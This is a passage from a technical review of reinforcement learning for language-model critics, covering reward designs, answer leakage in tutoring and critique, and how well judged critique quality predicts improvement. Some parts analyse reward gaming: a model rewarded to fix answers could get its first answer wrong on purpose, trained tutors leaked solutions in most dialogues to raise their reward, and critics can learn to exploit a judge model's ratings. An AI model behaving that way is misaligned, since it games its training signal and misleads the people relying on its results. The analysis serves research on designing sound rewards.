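| Full method | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |

On MATH, the first stage raised discrimination by 12 points but accuracy by less than two. The critic had become much better at spotting wrong answers, but its advice on fixing them had improved little. In one of Xi and colleagues' examples, the critic correctly called an answer wrong after the first stage but made a poor suggestion, and the revision was wrong too. After the second stage, it flagged the same answer and gave advice that led to a correct one.

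The version with the change reward gives a rough measure of the noise in these experiments, because its updates have the same average direction as the full method's. It scored 0.4 points lower on MATH and 2.8 points lower, or seven questions, on AQuA. This difference is probably chance, and the other gaps of two or three points on AQuA could be too. Xi and colleagues suggest that the final-answer reward did better because it directly matches the test, but that can't be a systematic advantage when the average direction is the same.

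Having a reward for verdicts also seems to matter more than when the critic learns to give them. On MATH, the second stage alone, which includes the verdict reward, came within a point of the full method. The order mattered more for web pages, where Meng and colleagues found that combining the two rewards helped only when training started with diagnosis.

Some of the second stage's benefit may come from longer training rather than from rewarding revisions. In the ablations, the version with only the first stage is the full method's critic after 500 of its 1,000 training steps. Accuracy on MATH also rose again, from 48.6% to 51.0%, when Xi and colleagues repeated both stages.

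### How much the refinement reward adds

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) controlled for the length of training, using two models with 14 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a version of Qwen that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which they call R1-Qwen. Each model served as the actor and as the starting point for its own critic.

They first fine-tuned the critics on about 10,000 critiques from a larger model, keeping only those with correct verdicts. On AIME25, a set of difficult competition problems, this raised the accuracy of the Qwen critic's verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%. But the actor's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%, compared with 14.4% without any critique. With R1-Qwen, verdict accuracy rose from 71.5% to 78.9%, while accuracy after revision fell from 52.1% to 51.4%.

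Tang and colleagues found that the fine-tuned critics often reached correct verdicts through flawed reasoning. The critics' advice was vague or only restated what the problem required. The Qwen critic's score of 80.6% may also overstate how well it judges answers. The actor gets about 86% of these problems wrong, so unless the test balanced right and wrong answers, a critic that called every answer wrong would have scored higher.

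Their reinforcement learning uses a reward with two parts:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right) + λ × (share of eight revisions that are right)

The second part of the reward counts only if the first answer was wrong and the critic labeled it wrong. For example, if λ is 1 and two of the eight revisions succeed, a critic that labels a wrong answer wrong gets a reward of 1.25. It gets 1 for labeling a right answer right, and 0 for any mistaken label. The actor revises only the answers that the critic labels wrong, so a critic can't raise its reward by making the actor rewrite right answers.

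The reward still encourages an uncertain critic to object slightly more often. Let *q* be the chance that an answer is wrong and *u* the chance that a revision would fix it. With λ at 1, objecting earns *q*(1 + *u*) on average and approving earns 1 − *q*, so objecting is better when

*q* > 1 / (2 + *u*)

The threshold is 0.5 if the actor can never fix the answer and 0.4 if it succeeds half the time. The threshold doesn't depend on how easily the actor abandons a right answer, because the critic loses the same amount for any false alarm.

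Revisions are expensive, so Tang and colleagues trained on verdicts alone for 600 steps, then added the refinement reward for another 300. As a control, they continued training another critic on verdicts alone. These are accuracies after revision with Qwen2.5-14B:

| Critic | AIME25 | AIME24 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Fine-tuned only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
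| Verdict reward, first phase | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Verdict reward, both phases | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows. The refinement reward itself added 1.6 points on AIME25, 1.3 on AIME24 and 2.1 on OlympiadBench, which is between a seventh and a quarter of the total gain over no critique. The effect was about the same size in a second comparison, where critics trained with both rewards from the start beat critics trained on verdicts alone by 1.0, 2.3 and 2.9 points. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a gain of 1.6 points is about half a problem, but scores were higher with the refinement reward in all six comparisons.

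Most of the improvement therefore came from training that did not use revisions. Fine-tuning also improved verdicts, but the two kinds of training changed the critiques differently, which may explain why fine-tuning failed. The fine-tuned Qwen critic wrote fewer than 500 tokens on average. During reinforcement learning, its output grew to about 3,500 tokens as it checked the solution in much more detail. A critic that has to find the error to reach its verdict can then report that error in its critique.

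R1-Qwen's accuracy barely changed when the refinement reward was added. It rose by 1.2 points on AIME25 and fell by 0.7 on AIME24 and 0.1 on OlympiadBench. Tang and colleagues did not run the longer control for this model, so even the small gain on AIME25 could come from the extra training. R1-Qwen already reasoned at length before any critic training, so there may have been less for the reward to improve.

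### Different weights for fixes and breakages

Two designs from 2026 give new values to the four rows of the reward table. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions in chemistry, biology and earth science and then reconsider their answers after criticism. *ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic for a model that decides whether a picture and its caption are sarcastic.

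| First answer | Revision | ReCrit | ProCrit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 | −1 |

ReCrit trains the actor, not the critic. The feedback comes from fixed templates that challenge the answer, request another check or express approval. The templates contain no information about the question, and ReCrit chooses their tone at random, so the tone doesn't indicate whether the actor's answer was right.

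The earlier algebra also applies to ReCrit's second answers. Once the first answer exists, only the difference in reward between a right and a wrong revision matters. That difference is 1.1 when the first answer was wrong and 1.6 when it was right, so ReCrit puts more weight on keeping right answers right than on correcting wrong ones, the opposite of Xi and colleagues' weighted reward.

Averaged over the three subjects, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model developed as follows. Fixes and breakages are shares of all questions.

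| Training | Fixes | Breakages | Accuracy after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Final-answer reward | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Separate rewards for the four outcomes | 7.5% | 3.3% | 50.1% |
| With the weights above | 7.3% | 2.2% | 51.2% |
| With more credit on the second answer | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| With a module that settles the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

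The final-answer reward made the model change its answer more often, but the additional corrections and mistakes cancelled out. Separating the four outcomes brought the largest single improvement. The algebra doesn't explain why this improvement was so large, since the final-answer reward also favours a right second answer over a wrong one. Xu, Zhou and colleagues point out that their rewards vary more within a group, which gives GRPO more to compare. But part of that variation comes from the first answers, which the revision can't change. In the last row, 2.6 points of the gain come from a third step, in which an additional model reads the candidate answers and reasons briefly before choosing one.

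ReCrit gives a model a reward of 1.0 for correcting a wrong first answer, but only 0.6 for being right both times. If training gave full credit for both answers, the model could benefit from getting the first one wrong on purpose. Xu, Zhou and colleagues put most of the credit on the second answer, and accuracy on the first rose only slightly, from 45.3% to 46.6%.

ProCrit gives the critic no reward for feedback that brings no visible improvement, which Xu, Wu and colleagues intended as a way to discourage generic comments. But the task has only two possible answers, "sarcastic" and "not sarcastic", so ProCrit's reward is the same as the change reward, which trains the critic in the same direction as the final-answer reward. ProCrit's rule would make a difference in a task with more than two possible answers, because it also subtracts a point when the actor replaces one wrong answer with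 another.

ProCrit adds a second reward to the final-answer reward, based on the critic's own rating of the draft from 0 to 2. The critic gains a point for giving a right draft the top rating or a wrong draft the bottom one, and loses a point for the reverse. On the main benchmark, the revised answers had an F1 score of 83.1, compared with 82.2 without the rating reward and 82.6 without the reward for fixes. Removing the reward for correct formatting had a similar effect (82.4), so these differences are weak evidence of which reward matters more.

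On posts from a different website, the trained critic lowered the actor's accuracy from 87.2% for the drafts to 85.7% for the revisions. The actor found more of the sarcastic posts but also mislabelled more of the sincere ones.

### Improvements that the critique did not cause

Even when the critic is also rewarded for good verdicts, the final-answer reward can be high because the actor improved its answer for reasons unrelated to the critique. Xi and colleagues collected 600 critiques that preceded successful fixes and had GPT-4o review them using the reference solutions. It rated 93.3% as high quality and found correct verdicts in 96.2%. In the remaining 3.8%, or about 23 cases, the critic misjudged the answer but the actor fixed it anyway, so the final-answer reward would have been 1. These critiques came from a critic already trained to give good verdicts, so a critic without that training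 would probably produce more such cases.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak critic comments on a stronger model's answers, and the strong model later trains on the critiques that pass two checks. The revised answer must be correct, and the critique must be relevant and useful as guidance. The paper adds the second check because checking only the revised answer could let through vague or irrelevant critiques.

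Kim and colleagues build a similar test into the reward. Their judge model takes the question, the first answer, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the actor followed the critique, whether that weakness improved, and whether everything still fits the original request. Its overall score, from 1 to 10, becomes the critic's reward. If the critic criticizes a story's dialogue and the actor improves only the ending, the score should be low. This combined reward did best in their creative-writing experiment, but it again depends on a model's rating of the critique, which critics can learn to exploit.

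### Answer leakage

A critique can earn the full final-answer reward by giving the right answer without explaining the error, a problem called answer leakage. The verdict reward doesn't prevent this, because the critic can also include a correct verdict.

The best evidence on how strongly this reward encourages leakage comes from tutoring. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to help a simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with mathematics problems. In about half of the dialogues the student began with its own attempt, and the tutor responded to it, much as a critic would. After the dialogue, the student tried the problem several times. The tutor's reward was

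share of the student's answers that are right − λ × (1 if any judge rejects the dialogue)

The judges were language models that checked whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether it was helpful. A separate model measured leakage in the final test.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Dialogues with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained on success alone (λ = 0) | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
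| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

With no penalty for leaking the solution, the tutor did so in nine dialogues out of ten. A moderate penalty removed almost three quarters of the leaks and lowered success by only about five points, so most of them were unnecessary. Removing nearly all the rest lowered success by another ten points. Leaks did not fall steadily as the penalty rose, since a penalty of 1.0 left more of them than one of 0.75.

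Models also give away solutions without this training. GPT-4o did so in 35% of dialogues and Qwen2.5-72B in 61%. A large model used as a critic without further training could therefore do the same.

#### When leakage matters

If a user only wants a right answer, it doesn't matter whether the critic leaked it to the actor. But the critic is then acting as a second problem-solver, and the developer should compare the revised answers with the critic's own, which can be used without a revision step. This comparison matters most when the critic is stronger than the actor, because almost any gain could then come from leakage.

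Leakage does more harm when the critique is meant for a supervisor. A supervisor who can't solve a problem can still check a claim such as "line 4 divides by a number that may be zero". If the critique only gives the answer as 48, the supervisor has two answers and no way to choose between them. An actor that is supposed to learn from critiques also learns little from leaked answers, because the answer to one problem is little help on the next.

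A critic can't give away an answer it is unable to find, so leakage is less of a worry when the critic is no better than the actor at solving problems. Xi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to solve MATH problems directly, and it reached 49.8%, well below the 58.4% that the unchanged actor reached with Critique-RL's critiques. Leakage could explain that result only if training on critiques produced a much better solver than training on solutions did. This is possible, because the critic starts from a draft that is often nearly right, but leakage is unlikely to account for the whole gain.

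How easily a critique gives away the answer also depends on the answer's form. ProCrit's task has only two labels, so even an honest critic reveals the right one when it tells the actor that its label is wrong. In multiple choice, each rejected option makes the right one easier to guess. A long program is harder to give away by accident, but a critic can still write out the corrected code.

#### Filters, masks and penalties

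Most projects rely on instructions to keep the critic from revealing the answer, like the one that Xie and colleagues gave CTRL's critic. Tang and colleagues ended theirs with "Do not expose any answer!" They also used simple rules to remove fine-tuning examples that risked revealing the solution. Their actor receives the critic's suggestions but not the long preceding reasoning, where the critic may have worked out the answer. These measures make the critic less likely to leak answers at the start, but neither project's reward penalizes leaking, so reinforcement learning could bring the leaks back.

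Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried to remove the benefit of leaking answers. Their tutor helps a student with one problem, and the student then takes a test on a variant with different numbers or a different story. During the test, the student sees its own side of the conversation, but every message from the tutor is replaced with "(hidden)". An answer stated by the tutor is useless because it belongs to another problem and the student can no longer read it, so the student can draw only on what it wrote in its own words during the tutoring.

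The tutor's reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

(success rate after the dialogue − success rate before) / (1 − success rate before)

A student who goes from 25% to 55% has made 0.30 of a possible 0.75, so the tutor earns 0.4. If the student does worse than before, the reward is simply the drop. (Macina and colleagues also reduce positive rewards for long-winded tutoring.)

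After this change, leaking the solution no longer affected the reward, so training neither encouraged nor discouraged it. When the reward measured only learning, the tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, and the student learned as much as it did from a tutor that didn't. Macina and colleagues therefore added a fixed penalty that applies, however much the student learned, if a judge model finds that the tutor said something false or gave away the solution. Because leaking no longer earns a reward that could offset the penalty, the same setting worked for tutors from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

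A developer could similarly test a critic by waiting until the actor has revised its answer, then hiding the critique and giving the actor a variant of the problem. This would favour critiques that explain a method over those that supply a result. It would work less well for errors specific to one answer, such as a misspelled variable in a program, because even a good critique of such an error wouldn't help the actor with the next problem.

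Any penalty also needs a definition of leakage. Searching the critique for the final answer would catch "48" but not full instructions for reaching it. Macina and colleagues' judge also counts a solution as given away when the tutor leaves only trivial work. By that standard, the successful critique of the chips program is a borderline case, because it never mentioned 48 but described a method that left the actor only one multiplication and two divisions.

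## Does the judged quality of a critique predict the improvement it brings?

The judged quality of a critique only partly predicts the improvement it brings. Critics with higher-rated critiques tend to bring larger gains, but the size of the difference in ratings is a poor predictor of the size of the gain. When two critiques address the same answer, the higher-rated one leads to the better revision more often than not. Few studies have tested this, and the result depends heavily on who or what does the rating.

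The claim that judged quality predicts improvement has two separate versions, one about averages and one about single answers. The first is that critics with higher average ratings bring larger average gains, and anyone who picks a critic from a leaderboard relies on it. The second is that when the same actor revises the same answer using each of two critiques, the better-rated critique leads to the better revision. Preference-based critique training relies on this second version because it trains critics on choices between critiques of the same answer.

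Critics with higher average ratings can bring larger average improvements even if ratings don't predict which critiques of a single answer will improve it. A large critic may write better-rated and more useful critiques than a small one because it understands more of the questions. But when it writes ten critiques of one answer, their ratings may be unrelated to which ones lead to a better answer.

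Pooling critiques of many different answers tests neither claim. Bad answers have the most room to improve, and they often have obvious flaws that are easy for critics to describe well. Critique ratings and answer improvements would then rise together even if the critiques made no difference.

### Two critiques of one answer

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, ran an early test of the claim about single answers. They took 100 questions with flawed answers, covering question answering, reasoning, entailment and summarisation. For each answer, they had two models, picked at random from eight, each write a critique.

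To score a critique, MetaCritique splits it into the smallest statements that make sense alone. GPT-4 writes a reference answer, used to measure precision, and a reference critique, used to measure recall. If six of a critique's eight statements are true and the critique covers four of the reference critique's seven statements, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.57 and the F1 score is 0.65.

GPT-4 then revised each answer with each critique, and both GPT-4 and human raters compared the revisions. The critique with the higher F1 score more often led to the better revision. Precision or recall alone predicted the better revision less well.

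This evidence is weaker because GPT-4 wrote the reference critiques, revised the answers and judged some of the results. A critique scored well if it matched GPT-4's own, and GPT-4 may revise answers best when the advice is close to what it would have written itself. All 100 answers also had flaws, so the test could not measure whether a critique would lead the actor to spoil a good answer.

A newer test, in *FeedEval* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2026), used a different model to revise. GPT-5.1 wrote eight pieces of feedback on each aspect of the writing in each school essay. Three small models trained to rate feedback judged whether it referred to the essay, whether a student could act on it, and whether it matched the marking scheme. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model standing in for a student, then revised 300 essays twice, once using the best-rated feedback and once using the worst-rated.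 Three education experts preferred the revision from the best-rated feedback 70.3% of the time.

The result is clear, but it comes from comparing feedback to which experts gave extremely different ratings. On a five-point scale of usefulness for revision, the best-rated feedback averaged 4.67 and the worst-rated 1.30. The worst-rated feedback still led to the better essay in three cases out of ten.

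A rough calculation shows how much weaker the prediction would be for an ordinary pair. The best and worst of eight ratings are typically about 2.85 standard deviations apart. If ratings and the quality of revisions follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, then

win rate of the best-rated ≈ Φ(2.85*r* / √(2(1 − *r*²)))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. A win rate of 70.3% implies an *r* of about 0.26. For two critiques picked at random, the better-rated one wins with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, which is about 58%. A developer who makes training pairs from random critiques would therefore have a preferred critique that is really the less useful one in about four pairs out of ten.

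The choice of rater mattered too. When GPT-5.1 picked the best and worst of the same eight pieces of feedback, the essays revised with its favourites did not consistently improve more, according to an automatic essay scorer. GPT-5.1 had also agreed with the experts about feedback less than the small trained model had. On whether a student could act on the feedback, GPT-5.1 matched the experts' choice 62% of the time, and the small model 86%. Sun and colleagues saw a similar gap when GPT-4 simply gave each model-written critique a score from 1 to 7. Its scores had a correlation of 0.39 with scores based on human labels, compared with 0.89 for MetaCritique, although the human scores used MetaCritique's formula, which gave it an advantage. Using a judge model that just reads a critique and gives it a number is the cheapest way to train a critic, but those numbers may be among the worst predictors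 of improvement.

### Comparing critics by their averages

*CriticEval* (2024), a benchmark for critiques, includes a small test of the claim about averages. Two actors revised the same answers using critiques from three sources. These are the results from the benchmark's objective evaluation:

| Source of the critiques | Critique score | Correction score, InternLM2-20B as actor | Correction score, Llama2-70B as actor |
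|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 2.24 | 7.15 | 5.33 |
| InternLM2-20B | 7.53 | 10.33 | 12.47 |
| Human annotators | 8.00 | 50.50 | 42.34 |

Sources with higher-rated critiques led to better corrections with both actors, and the same was true in the benchmark's subjective evaluation. But the improvement in corrections was not proportional to the increase in critique score. With InternLM2 as the actor, an increase of more than five points in critique score came with only a three-point gain in corrections, while the last half point came with a gain of 40. The human critiques scored exactly 8.00 in both evaluations, which suggests that 8 was a fixed reference point rather than a measurement. With only three sources, the two rankings would also match by chance one time in six.

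Yu and colleagues' human evaluation showed the same mismatch. Raters had very different opinions of three rival critics, but those opinions did not predict how well revisions based on their critiques would do. A high rating also doesn't guarantee that a critic is better than none. MetaCritique ranked Auto-J first among five sources of critiques and UltraCM third. Auto-J was also more useful than UltraCM in Yu and colleagues' experiments, which used different tasks from MetaCritique's, but actors did better with no critique than with one from either critic.

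Human annotators came fourth in Sun and colleagues' ranking, behind three models. Their critiques had the highest precision but low recall, because they contained only 3.3 statements on average, compared with 7.0 in GPT-4's reference critiques. In *CriticEval*, human critiques brought by far the largest gains. The two studies used different annotators and tasks, but the contrast is a reason to doubt scores that count how much a critique covers.

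#### Larger critics and larger actors

Kim and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of averages. On 1,000 examples from WritingBench, they replaced a smaller critic with a larger one and kept the first answer and the actor the same. A judge model rated each critique without seeing the revision, and rated uptake separately. The figures are the larger critic's average minus the smaller critic's, on a 10-point scale.

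| Actor | Change of critic | Critique rating | Uptake | Gain from revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8B to 32B | +0.165 | −0.169 | +0.060 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B to 32B | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8B to 32B | +0.102 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8B to 70B | +0.320 | +0.039 | +0.134 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B to 70B | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that a critique's rating is not enough to predict its usefulness to a given actor, because better ratings brought little extra gain and sometimes lower uptake. The table suggests a closer link between ratings and gains than this conclusion implies. The larger critic had both the better rating and the larger gain in all five comparisons, and the two largest increases in rating came with the two largest increases in gain.

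The gains look tiny partly because of the scale. A difference of 0.094 is 0.94 points on WritingBench's usual 100-point scale, about as much as Qwen3-8B gains from revising without any critique. The ratings also hardly changed, so a large effect on the revisions would have been surprising. The table does rule out the explanation that a better rating helps because the actor follows the advice more closely.

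In a second comparison, Kim and colleagues kept the first answer and the critique the same but used a larger actor. Uptake rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points and the gain by 0.31 to 0.56 points, several times as much as from a larger critic. They take this as evidence that the usefulness of a critique depends on the actor, which a rating of the critique alone cannot reflect. The rise in uptake supports this, but the rise in gain is harder to interpret because a larger model would probably have improved a smaller model's answer even without a critique, and this comparison had no control for that.

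Kim and colleagues report only the averages, so their experiment doesn't test the claim about single answers. They could have tested it by counting how often the better-rated critique led to the better revision, because both critics criticised the same 1,000 answers.

### What the ratings miss

Ambitious advice can earn a high rating and still be too hard for the actor to carry out. In one example from Kim and colleagues, calligraphy was supposed to shape the characters and themes of a martial-arts story. The smaller critic suggested a few local changes, such as adding a former rival and giving the mentor a stronger role, and the actor made most of them. The larger critic proposed a redesign in which the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue worked together. The judge rated the larger critic's advice higher, 9.00 against 8.33, but its uptake was lower, 3.50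 against 8.75. The actor added some symbols and improved one exchange of dialogue, but never connected the rival to the climax.

In another example, the larger critic's critique called for a love poem of 12 to 14 lines with a seasonal progression and a quiet ending. The revision had 17 lines, no progression and what Kim and colleagues call "another cosmic declaration". Kim and colleagues picked these cases because the ratings didn't match uptake, so the cases don't show how often such mismatches occur. They don't report whether these revisions were worse. On average, the larger Qwen critic brought slightly larger gains even where uptake fell, so following part of an ambitious critique may improve an answer more than following all of a modest one.

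The amount of detail in a critique also matters. Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) tested this with machine translation in *Feedback as an Interface*. An evaluator model scored a translation and commented on it, and another model rewrote the comment as a short version and a detailed one, keeping the same score, main problem and recommendation in both. In one case, a German sentence said that heart disease kills more people than all other causes combined, but the translation said "more than any other single factor". Both versions pointed out the mistranslation, but the detailed one also explained what the translation had got right and why the score was appropriate.

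Seven models revised translations in six language directions, and short feedback led to better translations than detailed feedback in all 42 combinations. On an automatic quality measure, the translations averaged 83.46 before revision, 83.30 after short feedback and 80.67 after detailed feedback. Even short feedback therefore lowered the average slightly, whereas a second attempt without feedback helped slightly. Liu and colleagues did not have anyone rate the two kinds of feedback, but a scoring method that rewards coverage would tend to give the detailed kind a higher score. Thoroughness was also the most common reason Yu and colleagues' raters gave for preferring critiques from the critic trained on preferences.

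A correct verdict is also a poor guide to the quality of the advice. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had graduate students check critiques that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had written about solutions to competition mathematics problems. An earlier benchmark counted a critique as good if its verdict was right. The students found that 81.3% of the critiques had the right verdict, but almost a third of those were poor because they missed the real error or objected to a correct step. RefCritic's fine-tuned critic had the same weakness. Its verdicts improved far more than the actor's revisions did.

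The students judged critiques with wrong verdicts only on whether they contradicted themselves, so a critique that consistently defended a wrong verdict counted as high quality. That is why most critiques with wrong verdicts appear good in the students' figures.

*RealCritic* scores a critique by whether the corrected solution is right, so it doesn't need ratings. The test contains 2,093 solutions by various models, about half of them right, so a critic that left every solution unchanged would score about 50%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, averaged 65.6%, and the other five models averaged between 55.1% and 61.0%.

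However, these scores don't isolate the effect of the critique, because the same model writes both the critique and the correction. A model could score well by solving the problem again without using its critique. GPT-4o averaged 58.6% when it answered the questions directly and 55.1% when it criticised and corrected other models' solutions, so the second score could come entirely from its ability to solve the problems. Tang, Li and colleagues checked 100 outputs and found that 98 put the critique first, as required, but this doesn't show whether the correction depended on the critique.

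A more accurate rater doesn't always give a better training signal either. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on a judge model's verdicts about their answers. When one judge, GPT-OSS-20B, gave scores from 0 to 10 instead of "true" or "false", its verdicts became less accurate in all four settings, yet the models trained on those scores did better in seven of eight comparisons. GRPO can't learn from tied scores, so the finer scores probably helped by producing fewer ties. The judge rated answers rather than critiques, but the same limit applies to a critic trained with GRPO.

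### TAIScore

Kim and colleagues' remedy is a combined reward called the Targeted Actionable Improvement Score, or TAIScore. The judge model first scores the critique itself, uptake, improvement on the point that the critique raised, and fit with the request. It then gives a final score, which becomes the reward. The four earlier scores are meant to guide the final one, but no formula combines them. The judge's instructions also call for a penalty if the revision became too long or strayed from the request.

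Unlike a rating of the critique alone, TAIScore would give little credit to the redesign of the martial-arts story, which the actor couldn't carry out. But it also gives a low reward to a true criticism the actor can't act on, so it doesn't help a critic learn to report problems that only a person could deal with.

The judge throughout was gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. To test whether the scores were specific to that model, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revisions, four for each of 200 prompts. When neither judge gave a tie, the two agreed on which of two critiques was better in 77.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. So the reward is not specific to one judge, though the two models may share some preferences that people don't.

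### Was it the content of the critique?

In the WritingBench test of the three rewards, Kim and colleagues also tried feedback from an untrained critic and two kinds of feedback unrelated to the particular answer. Only the feedback changed, and they counted every revision, good or bad. The gains are in points out of 100.

| Feedback | Gain after one revision | Gain beyond no critique |
|---|---|---|
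| None | +0.97 | – |
| The same general advice for every answer | +1.01 | +0.04 |
| A TAIScore critic's critique of a different answer | +0.55 | −0.42 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | +1.49 | +0.52 |
| Critic rewarded for the rating of its critiques | +1.90 | +0.93 |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 | +1.14 |
| Critic rewarded with TAIScore | +2.78 | +1.81 |

The controls show that the critiques help because of what they say about the particular answer. General advice to improve qualities such as clarity and relevance did no better than no advice. Shuffling the critiques, so that each answer received one meant for another, kept their style and length but removed their relevance. The actor still improved its answers slightly, but less than with no critique, so irrelevant advice seems to have hindered its revisions. About a third of the gain with TAIScore's critiques would have come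 from a second attempt alone.

A reader would easily rate the general and shuffled critiques low, so ratings would predict these results well, just as they separated the best from the worst feedback on school essays. Training a critic with ratings requires ranking several critiques that are all relevant and sensible, which is harder.

The critic trained on ratings is the best evidence for using them. Its reward never depended on a revision, yet its critiques helped almost twice as much as those of a far larger untrained model, once the benefit of a second attempt is subtracted. Training for higher ratings must have made the critiques more useful, unless the 8-billion-parameter critic was already better than the larger model before training. Kim and colleagues don't report how the critic did on this test before training, so that remains possible.

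TAIScore's lead over the other two rewards is larger than the difference between those two. Part of the lead may come from TAIScore's finer scale. The reward for better revisions could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, which produces many ties among four critiques. Giving all three rewards the same number of levels would show how much of the lead comes from better questions about the critique.

### Results after the actor learns from the revisions

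Kim and colleagues then used the critics to train the actor. Each critic's critiques produced one revision for each of 9,000 prompts. A judge that didn't see the critiques picked revisions better than the first answers, and 6,000 of these became preferred texts for DPO. The trained actor then answered new prompts without a critic. In the table, "creative" and "open questions" are two parts of HelloBench, and "research" is the share of key points that reports covered on DeepResearch-Gym.

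| Critic used to train the actor | WritingBench | HelloBench, creative | HelloBench, open questions | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.33 | 39.14 | 34.86 | 71.93 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 75.41 | 50.93 | 36.01 | 73.46 |
| Rewarded for ratings | 75.18 | 49.75 | 35.51 | 74.19 |
| Rewarded for better revisions | 75.63 | 45.14 | 35.35 | 74.37 |
| Rewarded with TAIScore | 75.96 | 53.78 | 36.48 | 75.21 |
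| TAIScore, with critic and actor trained in turns | 76.72 | 54.62 | 39.84 | 76.14 |

On creative writing, the critic rewarded for ratings scored higher than the one rewarded for better revisions, but its lead could be luck, because the two actors' scores had standard deviations of 4.3 and 2.5 points over three sets of answers. The untrained gpt-oss-120B beat both critics on both parts of HelloBench, although its critiques had brought the smallest immediate gain.

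These results are weaker evidence about the critiques than the immediate gains are. Because the judge discarded unsuccessful revisions, a critic whose advice often failed could still supply 6,000 good examples. The actor's score after training therefore depends on how good the successful revisions were, not on how often the critiques worked.

#### Matching the critic to the actor

Kim and colleagues also trained three copies of the critic with TAIScore, each using revisions by a different actor. They then used each one to train Qwen3-8B and measured the gain on WritingBench. Qwen3-8B gained 3.63 points with the critic trained using its own revisions, 2.75 with the one trained using Qwen3-4B's, and 2.29 with the one trained using Llama-3.2-3B's.

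In the earlier results, the critic rewarded only for ratings brought a gain of 2.85 points under the same actor training. So a critic that learned from another actor's revisions was no better for Qwen3-8B than one that had never learned from revisions. If this holds elsewhere, a refinement-based reward loses its advantage over ratings when the critic is trained with a different actor from the one that will use its critiques. But each result comes from one trained critic, and the difference between 2.75 and 2.85 is too small to mean anything.

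An actor also changes as it learns, so a critic that suited it at first may stop suiting it. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the critic and the actor in turns for three rounds, using the same total number of prompts and training pairs as in the single-round version. This produced the highest scores in the table. They attribute the improvement to the critic adapting to the actor. It could also come from the actor learning from its own newer and better revisions, since the single-round version used only the original actor's revisions. Training the actor for three rounds with a frozen critic would distinguish between these explanations.

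Judge models supplied the ratings, rewards and benchmark scores in all these experiments. The only human judgments came from three students, who compared final answers to 50 WritingBench prompts. The actor trained with the TAIScore critic beat the original actor on 42 prompts and lost on three. It beat the actor trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques on 35 and lost on seven. Training in turns beat the single-round version on 36 and lost on five. The margins are large, but the students never compared the TAIScore critic with the critics trained on ratings or on better revisions. All the trained critics came from one model, Qwen3-8B, and all the tasks were writing tasks without a checker.

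### Measuring the prediction within single answers

A proper test of the claim about single answers would need many critiques of each answer and many revisions for each critique. Suppose one actor writes 500 first answers to mathematics or programming problems, some right and some wrong, and one critic writes eight critiques of each. People and judge models rate the critiques without seeing any revisions. The actor then writes ten revisions under each critique, and a checker decides which are right. That takes 40,000 revisions, a quarter of the number Yu and colleagues used to train one critic. Another ten revisions of each answer, written without a critique, would show which critiques do harm.

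To remove differences between answers, the researchers would subtract each answer's average from its ratings and from its success rates. The measure of prediction is then the correlation between

(a critique's rating − the average rating for that answer)

and

(its success rate − the average success rate for that answer)

Luck limits how high this correlation can be. Let *V* be the variance of the true chance of success between critiques of the same answer, *N* the average variance due to the actor's luck in a single revision, and *m* the number of revisions per critique. Even a perfect rating would reach a correlation of only

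√(*V* / (*V* + *N*/*m*))

In the earlier example, half the critiques gave the actor a 30% chance of success and the other half 10%, so *V* is 0.01 and *N* is 0.15. The limit is then 0.25 with one revision per critique, 0.63 with ten and 0.85 with forty. The correlation of 0.26 estimated from the school essays may therefore understate how well the ratings predicted the true usefulness of the feedback. Dividing the measured correlation by the limit corrects for this understatement. With ten revisions per critique, researchers can estimate the limit by checking how well the success rate of five revisions predicts that of the other five.

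For tasks without a checker, the judge of the revisions should be a different model from the rater and should not see the critiques. Otherwise the two sets of scores could agree because they reflect the same preferences. Repeating the revisions with a second actor would show how well the critique ratings predict improvement in another model's answers.

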